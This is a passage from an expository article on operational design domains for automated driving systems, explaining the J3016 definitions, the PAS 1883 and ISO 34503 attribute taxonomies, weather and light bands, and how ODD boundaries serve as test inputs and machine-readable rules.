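# Operational design domains as the input boundary for testing learned components

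## What an operational design domain is and why testing needs one

An operational design domain (ODD) is a statement of the conditions that engineers have designed an automated driving system to handle, such as road type, weather, light, traffic and speed. A developer might write that a system drives on motorways, during the day, in no more than light rain. The term began in the car industry, and British and international standards bodies have since written specifications based on it.

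A buyer can learn from an ODD where a feature will switch on, and a regulator can compare it with the roads on which a company wants to operate. More fundamentally, test engineers need an ODD because they can check a system against its requirements only if they know which inputs the requirements apply to. For much conventional software, a range of numbers defines those inputs. A neural network that processes camera images has no useful range of that kind, and the ODD is the main candidate to replace it. It remains an open question whether anyone can state an ODD precisely enough to detect when a network's inputs have left it.

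### Automated driving systems and learned components

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International and better known as J3016. Its basic concept is the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task does not include deciding where to go and when. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform this entire task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS, because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the task with the driver.

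SAE International sorts driving automation into levels by how driving is divided between the person and the system. At Level 0 a person drives. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, while a human driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole task while engaged, and only these systems count as ADSs. A Level 3 system still depends on a person to take over on request if something fails or the vehicle is about to leave the ODD. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop without that person. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in having no ODD limits.

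A level therefore means little without its ODD. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else off their course. SAE International points out that a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to build, even though its level is lower.

A modern ADS combines ordinary programs with learned components, which get their behaviour from training on data. To make a pedestrian detector, for example, engineers collect many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training program adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until its output agrees with the marks. No line of the finished software describes what a pedestrian looks like. This affects testing in ways that are easiest to see by comparison with an ordinary program.

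### Testing against a requirement

In requirements-based testing, the tester starts from a written requirement and identifies the inputs it applies to. The tester then picks test cases from those inputs, works out the expected output for each from the requirement, runs the software, and checks whether the actual outputs match.

Suppose a speed limiter must cut engine power if the measured speed exceeds a limit set by the driver, and otherwise leave the power alone. The requirement covers measured speeds from 0 to 250 km/h and limits from 30 to 180 km/h. If speeds come in whole numbers and limits in steps of ten, there are 251 possible speeds and 16 possible limits, or 4,016 combinations, and a computer could run them all in moments.

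With the limit at 100, the requirement divides the speeds into two groups, 0 to 100 (leave alone) and 101 to 250 (cut). A tester can try only the ends of each group, 0, 100, 101 and 250, and do the same for the other limits, which makes 64 tests in all. Testing only the ends is justified because a reviewer can open the code, find a single comparison between two numbers, and see that the same thing happens at 57 and 58.

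The stated range also determines how to interpret a test result. If the sensor reports 300 km/h, the speed is outside the range and the limiter requirement does not apply. Another requirement should cover that case, perhaps one to report a sensor fault. The software can detect an out-of-range speed with one comparison because the bound and the input are in the same units.

Suppose a neural network that receives camera images has the requirement "detect pedestrians." The image format limits each pixel to a number between, for example, 0 and 255, but random static and a picture of the inside of a refrigerator also meet that limit. The relevant street scenes are a minute part of what the format allows, and nobody has a formula over pixel values that picks them out. There is also no rule for computing from the pixels whether a pedestrian is present (if there were, there would be no reason to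 train a network), so a person has to look at each test image and mark the answer. A reviewer can't read the parameters and confirm that the network treats all daylight images of adults alike, so the shortcut from 4,016 cases to 64 isn't available here.

An ODD addresses the first of these gaps, the missing bound. It specifies driving conditions, such as motorway, daylight and rain below a stated intensity, rather than pixel values. Test engineers can write these conditions down and look for them. But the bound is no longer in the same units as the input. Rainfall is measured in millimetres per hour and the network receives pixel values, so the one-line check that protected the speed limiter is not available.

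### The definition in J3016

The definition in the 2021 edition of J3016 is a single sentence, and nearly every phrase in it affects what a tester can do.

The definition of an operational design domain (ODD) begins with "operating conditions", which are conditions around the vehicle. They don't include faults such as a broken radar, and SAE International treats system failure and departure from the ODD as separate reasons for ending automated driving. An annex to the later international standard adds the vehicle's internal state under a wider term, "operational design conditions", which Chinese rules also use.

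The conditions are specific to "a given driving automation system or feature thereof", so each ODD belongs to one feature. A single car may have several features, such as a Level 3 function for traffic jams and a Level 4 function for parking, each with its own ODD. A feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables that ODD contains. The feature works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion, so good light and a dry road do not make up for missing lane markings.

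The core phrase of the sentence, "specifically designed to function", describes the manufacturer's intention. The manufacturer chooses the ODD, and SAE International notes that the choice may reflect revenue prospects or risk management as well as the limits of the technology.

The phrase "including, but not limited to" introduces the list of conditions and leaves it open. This is the most awkward phrase for a tester. A speed range has a minimum and a maximum, but with an open list the tester can't know whether every relevant condition has been tested.

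The J3016 definition then lists "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the "requisite presence or absence" of traffic or roadway characteristics. In one of J3016's examples, a vehicle operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. In another, a lorry carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on prescribed roads. "Presence or absence" matters because an ODD can require some things and exclude others. For example, a motorway feature may need clear lane lines and no roadworks.

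A note to the definition allows for brief lapses in the required conditions. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues with the help of a digital map or the vehicle ahead. This need not count as an ODD exit, the event in which conditions stop satisfying the ODD, because the ADS itself determines when a change is serious enough to require a handover. When the lines later fade for longer, the system asks the human to take over. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves the tester without an expected output for a gap of intermediate length, because neither continuing nor handing over would contradict the ODD as written. One remedy is to write the duration into the condition. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international ODD standard usually cited as ISO 34503, gives the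 example of a boundary set at up to two minutes of heavy rainfall.

The definition took some years to reach this form. The first version of J3016, issued in January 2014, used "driving mode" where later versions have "operational design domain". SAE International replaced that version with the 2016 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions*, and now advises against the older term because it is imprecise and leaves out many relevant conditions. ACT Research's *what is operational design domain* gives an intermediate wording, in which the conditions are "including, but not limited to, driving modes". This wording probably dates from 2016, since the 2014 version had no ODD and a British specification that relies on the 2018 edition already has the present core wording. The change helped testers because the current definition names kinds of conditions that instruments can record, such as weather,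 place and time of day, whereas "driving modes" does not specify what to measure.

In September 2026, SAE International replaced the 2021 text of J3016 with a new edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* that rewords the short descriptions of the levels. It describes Levels 3 and 4 as automated driving "under defined conditions", and those conditions are the ODD. SAE International cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions of the levels.

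The 2021 wording is still the published one internationally. SAE International and ISO issued it jointly as PAS 22736, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to the 2021 J3016. ISO has marked PAS 22736 for revision, and the entry for the revised *Taxonomy and definitions* from DIN, the German standards institute, gives August 2023 as the start of that work. ISO 34503 does not define "operational design domain" in its own list of terms. It uses the PAS 22736 definition through an undated reference, which means the latest edition applies, so a new wording in PAS 22736 would carry over into ISO 34503 without any edit to that standard.

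### Intended, safe or permitted

The British Standards Institution published *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) as PAS 1883, three years before ISO had an ODD specification. It repeats the core of the J3016 definition almost word for word, including "specifically designed to function". But its scope refers to attributes within which an ADS "is designed to function safely", and its introduction refers to the environment within which an ADS "can perform" the driving task safely. ISO 34503 is similarly inconsistent, with "designed to function" in its scope, "designed to operate safely" in its fifth clause, and "can perform" in its introduction. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, keeps to the conditions in which a system is designed to function.

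Adding "safely" changes the meaning of the definition, because "can perform safely" describes how the vehicle behaves, which somebody has to discover, while "designed to function" describes only a design decision.

An ODD can also describe where a vehicle is permitted to operate. Khastgir describes the ODD definition as an essential step in defining the "safe and legal operation" of the system, and both PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 allow a city council to write an ODD into the specification for a mobility service it wants to buy. The council does not design the vehicle, and its ODD records where it wants a vehicle to operate or will let one operate. J3016 does not settle how far legal limits belong in an ODD. Under J3016, business considerations may shape an ODD, but a vehicle confined to the United States by law or commerce can still be Level 5, with an ODD that counts as unlimited.

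The three meanings can easily refer to different sets of conditions. For example, a manufacturer might design a motorway feature for use by day and night. Trials might show that it misses dark debris on the road at night, and the authorities might approve it for only two named motorways. The intended domain would then include night driving, the safe domain would exclude it, and the permitted domain would cover only those two motorways.

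The difference between the first two is the one that matters for testing. Suppose the developer has declared an ODD, *D*, that includes rain up to 10 mm/h, and the car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle in a test at 8 mm/h. If *D* records an intention, the developer has claimed that the system performs correctly in every condition in *D*, so the failed test refutes that claim and shows that the system has a fault.

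If instead the ODD is by definition the set of conditions in which the system performs safely, the same failure shows only that rain at 8 mm/h was never inside it. The developer corrects the boundary to, say, 2.5 mm/h, and the failure no longer counts as a fault. Under this definition, "the system is safe throughout its ODD" is true of every system, even a very bad one, and no test could disprove it, because any condition in which a system fails is excluded from its ODD.

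J3016 applies the first reading to levels. SAE International treats the level as something the manufacturer assigns, so a feature designed as Level 5 does not become Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle. It is a Level 5 feature with a performance deficiency. The same approach works for ODDs, where a failure inside the specified domain is a deficiency and does not shrink the domain.

Shrinking an ODD after a bad test is not wrong in itself. Keeping a vehicle out of heavy rain is a real safety measure, and ISO expects the definition to go through iterations during development, gradually covering more or less. (PAS 1883 mentions only an increase.) But the developer has to fix *D* before a round of tests and record any failure as a failure of that version. A new boundary also changes what the system must do. At 8 mm/h, the correct behaviour used to be braking for the stationary vehicle.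 Under the narrower ODD, the system must refuse to engage, or hand over or stop in good time, so it must be able to tell 8 mm/h of rain from 2. Detecting that difference may be no easier than the original driving task.

### One motorway feature and five terms

ISO defines three terms related to the ODD that are easy to confuse with it and with one another, and distinguishes all of them from a scenario. A hypothetical Level 3 motorway feature shows the differences.

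| Term | What it describes | For the motorway feature |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions for which engineers designed this feature | Any motorway in the country, daylight, rain below 2.5 mm/h, visible lane markings |
| Operational domain (OD) | Any set of operating conditions, for whatever purpose | The weather and traffic of a mountain motorway over ten years, or the artificial rain on a test track |
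| Target operational domain (TOD) | The conditions in which people will expect the feature to operate after deployment | The 60 km of motorway between two particular cities, all year round |
| Current operational domain (COD) | The conditions around the vehicle at this moment | Kilometre 31 at 16:40, daylight, rain at 4 mm/h, markings visible |
| Scenario | A sequence of events, with the behaviour of those taking part | A lorry moves into the lane 30 m ahead and brakes |

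OD is the general term, and the other domains are sets of conditions picked out for a purpose. The ODD belongs to a product and the TOD to a place. The COD changes from minute to minute, and comparing it with the ODD shows whether the feature may keep driving. At kilometre 31 it may not, because the rain is too heavy, even though the other three conditions hold.

A scenario includes events, which none of the domains do. The ODD may allow for lorries on the road, but a particular lorry braking at a particular moment is part of a scenario. According to ISO, engineers first analyse the ODD to create a set of test scenarios, and then choose behaviours for the ADS to perform, including undesired ones that test its response.

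The lorry's manoeuvre can take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and the expected output changes accordingly. In light rain the feature should avoid the lorry and continue. In a downpour it should already have handed over control or refused to engage. Testers therefore need the ODD both to choose the input and to determine the correct output. ISO calls for tests on both sides of the boundary and across it.

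Clause 5 of ISO 34503 describes the relation between the ODD and the TOD in two different ways. It first states that the TOD will often "be a superset of the ODD properties", meaning that the place contains more than the design covers. A few paragraphs later, it states that the ODD of any ADS operating within the TOD can be expected to be a superset of the TOD, meaning that the design covers everything in the place and possibly more. Both can be true of the same system only if the ODD and the TOD are identical. The clause ends by allowing either arrangement, depending on the design, and calls for risk mitigation where the TOD is larger.

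The definition of the TOD in the same clause explains how this came about, because it covers two different sets of conditions, those that an ADS "may experience" and those that it "is required to safely operate in". The first set, *W*, is everything that can happen on those 60 km of motorway in a year, including snow, a loose horse and a flooded underpass. The second, *R*, is the list of conditions that the operator's contract requires the feature to handle. The first account is about *W* and makes the point that some conditions will fall outside the ODD. The second is about *R*, and ISO comes close to saying so when it adds that the TOD can be viewed as a requirement that every ADS's ODD must meet. The two accounts are compatible, because a sound deployment needs *R* to lie wholly inside the ODD, *D*, while some of *W* will almost certainly lie outside it.

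Even then, "superset" is the wrong word for the first account, because *W* and *D* overlap without either containing the other. The ODD in the example covers every motorway in the country, while the TOD covers only one stretch of one motorway. Snow on that stretch is in *W* but not *D*, and a sunny afternoon on a motorway 300 km away is in *D* but not *W*.

A tester can sort conditions by whether they fall in *D*, *W* or both. In conditions that fall in both, the feature has to drive correctly. Conditions in *W* but outside *D* will occur in service, so the feature has to recognise that it has left *D* and respond safely. Testing for conditions in *D* but outside *W* can wait until somebody deploys the feature elsewhere. ISO recommends comparing the developer's ODD with what stakeholders need at the deployment site before the feature is deployed. It also acknowledges that no practical ODD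 will cover every attribute or occurrence in a TOD, so some conditions in *W* will always fall outside *D*.

### Why Level 5 has no limits

ISO 34503 applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4. For Level 5, it states only that the ODD is unlimited and operation is possible everywhere. Level 4 differs from Level 5 in having a limited ODD, so an ADS with any design restriction on weather, place or time of day is by definition not Level 5.

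SAE International limits Level 5 to the road conditions, within the vehicle's region of the world, in which a typically skilled human driver could reasonably operate a conventional vehicle. A white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice may therefore stop a Level 5 vehicle too, and it would then pull over and wait. The 2026 description of Level 5 is automated driving "under all conditions in which humans can drive".

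The limit on a Level 5 system refers to human ability and names no measurable attribute. Drivers disagree about when fog has become too thick, and no instrument can measure the point at which a typically skilled driver would stop. Like "detect pedestrians", this limit is clear enough to most people but of no use for deriving test cases. The ODD can serve as a boundary for testing at Levels 3 and 4, where its value depends on how well the people who write it have chosen and measured the conditions they list.

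## The attributes listed in PAS 1883 and ISO 34503

PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 each provide a taxonomy of conditions that people can choose from when they write an ODD. Each taxonomy divides broad attributes, such as weather, into narrower ones, such as rainfall. The two taxonomies share most of their attributes because ISO 34503 drew on the British PAS 1883.

### The three branches

PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 both divide operating conditions at the top level into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is what stays in one place, environmental conditions are mostly weather and light, and dynamic elements are things that move, including the automated vehicle itself. The table follows the 2020 edition of PAS 1883, for which Khastgir was the technical author.

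| Branch | Main parts | Examples of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones | Geo-fenced areas, school zones, regions, places where tall buildings block positioning signals |
| | Drivable area | Road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge, surface |
| | Junctions | Roundabouts, T-junctions, crossroads |
| | Special structures | Bridges, tunnels, toll plazas, rail and pedestrian crossings |
| | Fixed road structures | Buildings, street lights, bollards, vegetation |
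| | Temporary road structures | Roadworks, detours, refuse collection |
| Environmental conditions | Weather | Wind, rainfall, snowfall |
| | Particulates | Mist and fog, sand and dust, smoke, volcanic ash |
| | Illumination | Day, night, position of the sun, cloud, artificial light |
| | Connectivity | Links to other vehicles and to infrastructure, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Density, volume, flow rate, types of road user, emergency vehicles |
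| | Subject vehicle | The automated vehicle's own speed |

ISO 34503 keeps this structure with small changes. For example, it adds air temperature to the weather attributes and includes ports, freight distribution centres and mobile work zones among the zones.

The drivable area has the most detail. Its geometry attributes cover the plan view (straight or curved), the cross-section (divided or undivided, with or without barriers) and the side view (uphill, downhill or level). The surface attributes cover the material, damage such as potholes or ruts, and anything lying on top, such as standing water, leaves or oil.

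An attribute's place in the tree can matter to a tester. Rain is an environmental condition, but a wet road is scenery because wetness is a state of the surface. Roads stay wet for some time after a shower, so an ODD that excludes rain does not automatically exclude wet roads. Parked cars count as traffic and are therefore dynamic elements. Traffic lights and opening bridges are scenery because ISO 34503 classifies things by whether their position is fixed, not by whether their state changes.

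Both documents treat all attributes as equally important. A tester with time to cover only tunnels or only fog has to choose between them using other information, such as accident data or knowledge of the sensors.

### Numbers for weather and light

Numerical bands appear almost only in the environmental branch. The list of units in PAS 1883 has six entries (kelvin, kilometre, lux, millimetre per hour, metre per second and okta, which is an eighth of the sky), and all of them serve to describe weather or light. Traffic density and flow have no unit at all. The main bands from Khastgir are these:

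| Attribute | Bands |
|---|---|
| Rainfall | Light: below 2.5 mm/h. Moderate: 2.5 to 7.6. Heavy: 7.6 to 50. Violent: 50 to 100. Cloudburst: above 100 |
| Snowfall, by visibility | Light: more than 1 km. Moderate: 0.5 to 1 km. Heavy: less than 0.5 km |
| Wind | The 13 steps of the Beaufort scale, from calm (0 to 0.2 m/s) through gale (17.2 to 20.7) to hurricane force (32.7 and above) |
| Ambient light | Day: above 2,000 lux. Low ambient light: between day and night. Night: below 1 lux |
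| Cloud | Clear: 0 to 1 okta. Partly cloudy: 1 to 7. Overcast: 8 |

A rainfall figure means little without its averaging time and area, and Khastgir requires an ODD to state both. Suppose rain falls at 60 mm/h for one minute and then stops for nine. The average over the first minute is 60 mm/h, which is violent rain, but the average over all ten minutes is 6 mm/h, which is moderate. A feature designed for moderate rain has therefore left its ODD if the one-minute average is used, but not if the ten-minute average is used. Averaging over an area has a similar effect, because a weather radar gives one value for a whole cell of its map and the rain at the car may be much heavier. Even a perfect rain gauge on every car would not solve this problem, because it comes from how rainfall is defined.

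The wind rules similarly call for an average over a stated interval, preferably between two and ten minutes, and a separate three-second gust value. The Beaufort speeds refer to wind 10 m above open, flat ground, well above the roof of a car.

The rain bands are optional, and a developer may choose others. The snow bands are compulsory in the 2020 text, even though they depend on how far a person can see when snow alone limits the view. Khastgir chose visibility because snowfall rates are hard to measure and because the trouble may come from snow building up on surfaces. Fog has a better-defined measure, the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. But both kinds of visibility apply directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths, such as ordinary cameras, and not to radar.

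The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020), an industry programme affiliated with SAE International, lists typical outdoor light levels in its *Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain*. Full daylight is about 10,750 lux, an overcast day about 1,075, a very dark day 107 and deep twilight about 1. The British threshold for day is 2,000 lux, so an overcast day counts as low ambient light, as does deep twilight, which is about a thousand times darker. An engineer who writes "daylight only" using that threshold therefore excludes many overcast afternoons, probably without meaning to.

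### What an entry commits the developer to

The most important rule for using the tree, in both PAS 1883 and ISO 34503, is that a developer who chooses a high-level attribute takes on all the sub-attributes below it, whether or not the ODD mentions them. Under PAS 1883, an ODD that lists "junctions" without further detail covers fifteen kinds: five kinds of intersection, and five kinds of roundabout that each come with or without traffic signals. Listing "rain" and using the standard bands likewise includes cloudbursts. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD therefore needs to state that limit, which is the example ISO 34503 gives.

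This inheritance rule favours the tester, because a developer whose car fails at a mini-roundabout can't reply that the ODD never mentioned mini-roundabouts. But the rule covers only sub-attributes listed in the taxonomy. PAS 1883 names hail and freezing rain in a note, as things a developer may take into account, rather than as sub-attributes of weather, so it is unclear whether an ODD that includes "weather" includes hail.

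ISO also made the lists less strict. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Khastgir writes that the drivable area "shall be classified" into its parts, while ISO uses "shall" mostly for the upper levels of scenery and "should at least" for the lower ones, so two developers can both follow ISO 34503 and produce somewhat different trees.

Developers may also add attributes to the tree, but ISO 34503 requires them to put each one in the right place, justify it and avoid conflicts with existing attributes. They may ignore attributes that are irrelevant to their system. The tree is therefore as open-ended as the list of conditions in the J3016 definition.

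*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) extends part of the ISO 34503 tree with concepts from the development of automated vehicles. The resulting 232 concepts include 55 road markings, 27 types of traffic signage and 96 elements of scenery, but no moving objects. The paper uses them to test whether vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can recognise ODD conditions in photographs without special training.

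ISO 34503 has a specific rule for zones that is not in the 2020 edition of PAS 1883. If an ODD contains a zone, everything inside the zone belongs to the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it. ISO 34503 also notes that a geo-fence may imply attributes from the other branches. On this reading, a developer who draws a boundary around a Scottish town has accepted its steep streets and winter fog, even if the ODD mentions neither. This is convenient, but the developer has to know the town well enough to list the exceptions.

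AVSC bases its whole method on places rather than types of road for a related reason. Labels such as "arterial" are subjective, and two roads with the same label can differ in many ways that affect an automated vehicle. The developer first maps the routes, then records their infrastructure and local weather, then tests the system there to find what it should avoid, and finally writes the description. The method suits the fleets of Level 4 vehicles for which AVSC wrote it, but is less suitable for a private car that its owner may drive on any motorway in the country.

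The hardest rule to satisfy is ISO 34503's requirement that whoever writes the ODD supply an objective measurement for every attribute. Lane width is easy to measure in metres. Lane markings are harder because the standard offers the values clear, blurred, none and temporary, but no test for deciding when a worn line counts as blurred.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO 34503 tree into a template that a computer can process. In its example, lane width is a number that must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 m. The state of the lane markings is four yes-or-no values, with "clear" set to yes and the rest to no. The program can check that someone has set these values, but not whether the markings on the road are clear. To meet the ISO rule, a developer would have to add something measurable, perhaps the contrast between the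 line and the road surface at a stated distance.

### From PAS 1883 to ISO 34503

BSI published the first edition of PAS 1883 in August 2020, sponsored by the UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that BSI can produce quickly when an industry needs one. The steering group included the Met Office, Britain's weather service, and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. This may explain why the weather clauses are much more exact than the traffic clauses.

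The ISO project was originally meant to define "basic test procedures for attributes of the ODD", according to an early description in *ISO/AWI 34503* by ASAM, an association that develops data formats for vehicle testing. ISO had excluded test procedures from the scope by the time a draft went to a vote between July and September 2022.

That draft also defined its terms more loosely. It defined the OD as the "real-world conditions that an ADS may experience" and added only "during its deployment" for the TOD, so the two were hardly distinct. The published standard of August 2023 separated them by widening the OD.

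ISO 34503 added the terms OD, TOD and COD, the zone rule, a requirement for objective measurement, and a chapter on the format of an ODD. That chapter covers how to write inclusions, exclusions and conditions, which PAS 1883 had left outside its scope. The two documents are still clearly similar. For example, both illustrate dependent attributes with a vehicle whose top speed falls from 70 to 40 when it rains, though PAS 1883 gives the speeds in miles per hour and ISO 34503 in kilometres per hour.

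Neither document covers basic test procedures or monitoring requirements for the attributes. Under both, however, developers must demonstrate test procedures for the attributes they declare, and the vehicle or its operator should keep track of current conditions. A developer who declares light rain must therefore show that the system copes with it, but must decide alone how many test runs are enough and how accurately the car has to sense the rain's intensity.

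After ISO 34503 was published, BSI turned PAS 1883 into a guide to implementing it. The current edition, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (March 2025), is free and 32 pages long. It explains the ISO grammar in more depth, adds examples and removes the material that the ISO standard replaced. It also adds attributes to the tree for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

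The draft scope of BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, released for public comment, mentions detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time, which is where the 2020 figures most needed improvement. The draft still excludes test procedures and monitoring requirements, and it lists "format" as both covered and excluded.

The 2023 text is still the only edition of ISO 34503 in ISO's catalogue. SAE International has worked on its own taxonomy, J3259. In July 2022, Straub's *Taxonomy and Definition of Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Driving Automation Systems* described J3259 as a new work item with a draft framework, and SAE does not appear to have published it since.

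The nearest American counterpart is therefore the best practice that AVSC issued in April 2020, four months before the first edition of PAS 1883. AVSC's rain bands have the same limits as those in PAS 1883, at about 2.5 and 7.6 mm/h, but stop at "heavy". Its snow bands match the British ones. AVSC holds that the manufacturer has to declare the ODD because an ODD is partly a business decision, so an outsider can't work out all of it by testing the vehicle.

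### The checklist for a motorway feature

An annex to the 2020 edition of PAS 1883 contains a completed checklist. Khastgir's example permits motorways, A-roads and B-roads, so removing A-roads and B-roads makes it a checklist for a motorway feature. A tester can derive two tests from most rows, one inside the ODD and one outside it.

| Attribute | Entry in the checklist | Test inside the ODD | Test outside the ODD |
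|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorways yes, minor roads no | Drive on a motorway | Refuse to engage on a minor road |
| Number of lanes | At least two | Two lanes | One lane |
| Lane width | At least 3.7 m | 3.7 m | 3.6 m, as at some roadworks |
| Lane type | Traffic lanes only | Traffic lane | Bus lane |
| Side of the road | Left-hand traffic | A British motorway | A French motorway |
| Curves | "Up to 1/500 m" | Radius of 600 m | Radius of 400 m |
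| Surface | Asphalt or concrete | Concrete | Gravel |

From this, the tester knows what sort of road to look for and at which widths and curves the correct behaviour changes. The checklist also permits uphill, downhill and level stretches. Two surfaces, three gradients and a straight or curved course make twelve kinds of motorway, and a test team could drive on all of them.

The checklist's row on curves gives 1/500 m as a "radius of curvature", but Khastgir presumably meant curvature, which is one divided by the radius. A curvature of up to 1/500 per metre means a radius of at least 500 m, which is a gentle bend. Taken literally as a radius, 1/500 m is 2 mm. A version of the same ODD written in sentences allows only radii below that figure, which rules out every curve on every road. A program would apply this limit as written, although a human reader easily corrects it.

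Other rows are ambiguous in ways that correcting the units would not fix. The checklist excludes emergency lanes, which could mean either that the feature must not drive in one or that the motorway must not have one. It also excludes barriers on the edge of the road. Most motorways have a barrier on at least one side of the carriageway, so a strict reading would leave few places to test.

The checklist's omissions are a larger problem. All its rows concern the drivable area, which is one of six parts of scenery, and even there it has no row for lane markings, slip roads, or water and ice on the surface. It also omits tunnels, roadworks, weather, light and traffic. The version written in sentences adds one exception, that the feature may not use motorways in rainfall. A tester working only from the checklist would have no reason to apply this limit.

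A fuller example in the same annex shows that the missing rows are not hard to write. It describes the Capri project, a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, and allows wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light and moderate snow, and both day and night. The rain limit falls inside the "heavy" band (7.6 to 50 mm/h), so the word "heavy" could not have expressed it. Here too the two versions disagree, because the checklist permits snow on the ground in "small depths only" while the sentences permit it without a limit.

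If the developer of the motorway feature fills in every branch of the tree, the tester will know a great deal about the road and the weather but rather little about the images the camera will deliver. On a concrete motorway in the late afternoon, white lines may stand out sharply, then disappear into the glare when the road turns towards the sun. The tree has attributes for the sun's height and direction and for a wet surface, but none for the contrast between the lines and the road in the image, which also depends on the age of the paint and the camera's exposure.

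According to AVSC, developers use "moderate rain" in an ODD as a proxy for how much the rain obstructs the sensors, so that people can form a rough idea of when the service will run. The phrase does not mean that the vehicle measures rainfall. AVSC adds that such terms may be unsuitable for judging afterwards how the system should have behaved, which is what testers use them for.

Some of the concepts that Ünal and colleagues added come closer to describing the image. They include 42 "trigger conditions", which are properties of the surroundings that can cause trouble for an automated vehicle, such as a sign that has become hard to read. ISO lists regulatory, warning and information signs, but stakeholders can choose whether to define a sign's quality. If they don't, a new speed-limit sign and one so faded that the number is barely legible have the same entry in the ODD.

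## Writing an ODD so that a program can apply it

A completed checklist of attributes helps a person plan tests. A program that must decide whether the conditions it receives at one moment are inside the ODD also needs rules, because some conditions are acceptable only in certain combinations.

### Why a checklist is not enough

In the annex to PAS 1883, Khastgir gives an example of an ODD that allows motorways only when there is no rainfall. Suppose this ODD covers two types of road, motorways and A-roads, and two kinds of weather, dry and rainy. It allows three of the four combinations, leaving out motorways in the rain. A checklist with "yes" against every entry allows all four. Changing either "motorway" or "rain" to "no" leaves only two, and no set of yes and no entries allows exactly three.

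The same thing happens with numbers. ISO 34503 describes a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h without rain and up to 40 km/h in rain. A checklist that gives 70 km/h as the top speed allows 65 km/h in the rain, while one that gives 40 km/h excludes 65 km/h on a dry day, which the developer designed the system to handle. A checklist with one row per attribute can only describe a rectangle on a graph of rainfall against speed, but this ODD is L-shaped.

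A rule is much shorter than a row for every combination, since ten attributes with three values each have 59,049 combinations. Khastgir uses a rule in the version of the ODD written in sentences. Engineers can also fit the shape of the region to recorded data, though a regulator may find the result harder to read than a rule. PAS 1883 makes it optional to define dependencies between attributes in a prescribed format, but ISO made it a requirement.

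### The format in ISO 34503

Clause 12 of ISO 34503 contains that format. It covers the definition mode, human readability, inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements, relationships between attributes, objective boundaries, and how statements combine.

The PAS 1883 annex gives example sentences for most of these. An inclusion begins "we allow" and lists values, such as asphalt and concrete. An exclusion begins "we do not allow" and might list gravel and cobblestones. A conditional statement makes one attribute depend on another, as in the rule on motorways in rainfall. A boundary is objective if two people with the same measurements must reach the same answer, as with "at least 3.7 m" but not "wide lanes". The text must also be readable, because ISO expects the driver or dispatcher to understand the limits.

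The definition mode determines whether an ODD includes conditions that no statement mentions. Restrictive mode excludes them and permissive mode allows them. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* that the mode can be set for the whole ODD or for individual attributes. They borrow the idea for farm machinery, whose ODD must cover soil and crops as well as driving.

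The fullest account of the modes is in the concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable ODD format from the standards association ASAM. The trade news site eMove360 (2022) dates its announcement to February 2022. ASAM leans towards restrictive mode as the overall setting, citing an argument from a British project that built a catalogue of test scenarios. The argument is that J3016 limits an ODD to conditions for which a system is "specifically designed to function", and developers are unlikely to have designed a system specifically for conditions they did not foresee.

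In restrictive mode, however, an ODD needs an entry for every attribute that always has some value, such as lighting, road surface and side of the road. If an ODD lists only motorways and light rain, it excludes both day and night, because they are in the taxonomy but not in the ODD, and the feature can never run. One of ASAM's proposed notations avoids this by giving unmentioned attributes default values, but the boundary then depends on defaults that somebody else may have chosen.

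In permissive mode, the same two entries admit tunnels, gravel and thick fog. A permissive ODD can also grow when its taxonomy changes, even if nobody edits the ODD. In ASAM's example, a taxonomy has four grades of rainfall and someone later adds "cloudburst". A permissive ODD that doesn't mention cloudbursts now includes them, while a restrictive one still excludes them. This is a practical risk, since BSI added several kinds of road user to its taxonomy in 2025. Developers can guard against it by naming the edition of the taxonomy in the ODD.

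Fixing the edition also avoids a clash between two rules. If a restrictive ODD lists "rainfall" as a whole, the inheritance rule suggests that a kind of rainfall added to the taxonomy later is included. But ASAM's rule for restrictive mode excludes anything that was missing from the taxonomy when the author wrote the ODD.

### The ODD as a function

In one of the two notations in its concept paper, ASAM gives an ODD specification a formal meaning. The specification maps every possible assignment of values to either true or false. If the taxonomy has *n* attributes, and *D*₁ to *D*ₙ are the sets of values they can take, the specification is a function:

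```
f : D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ → {true, false}
```

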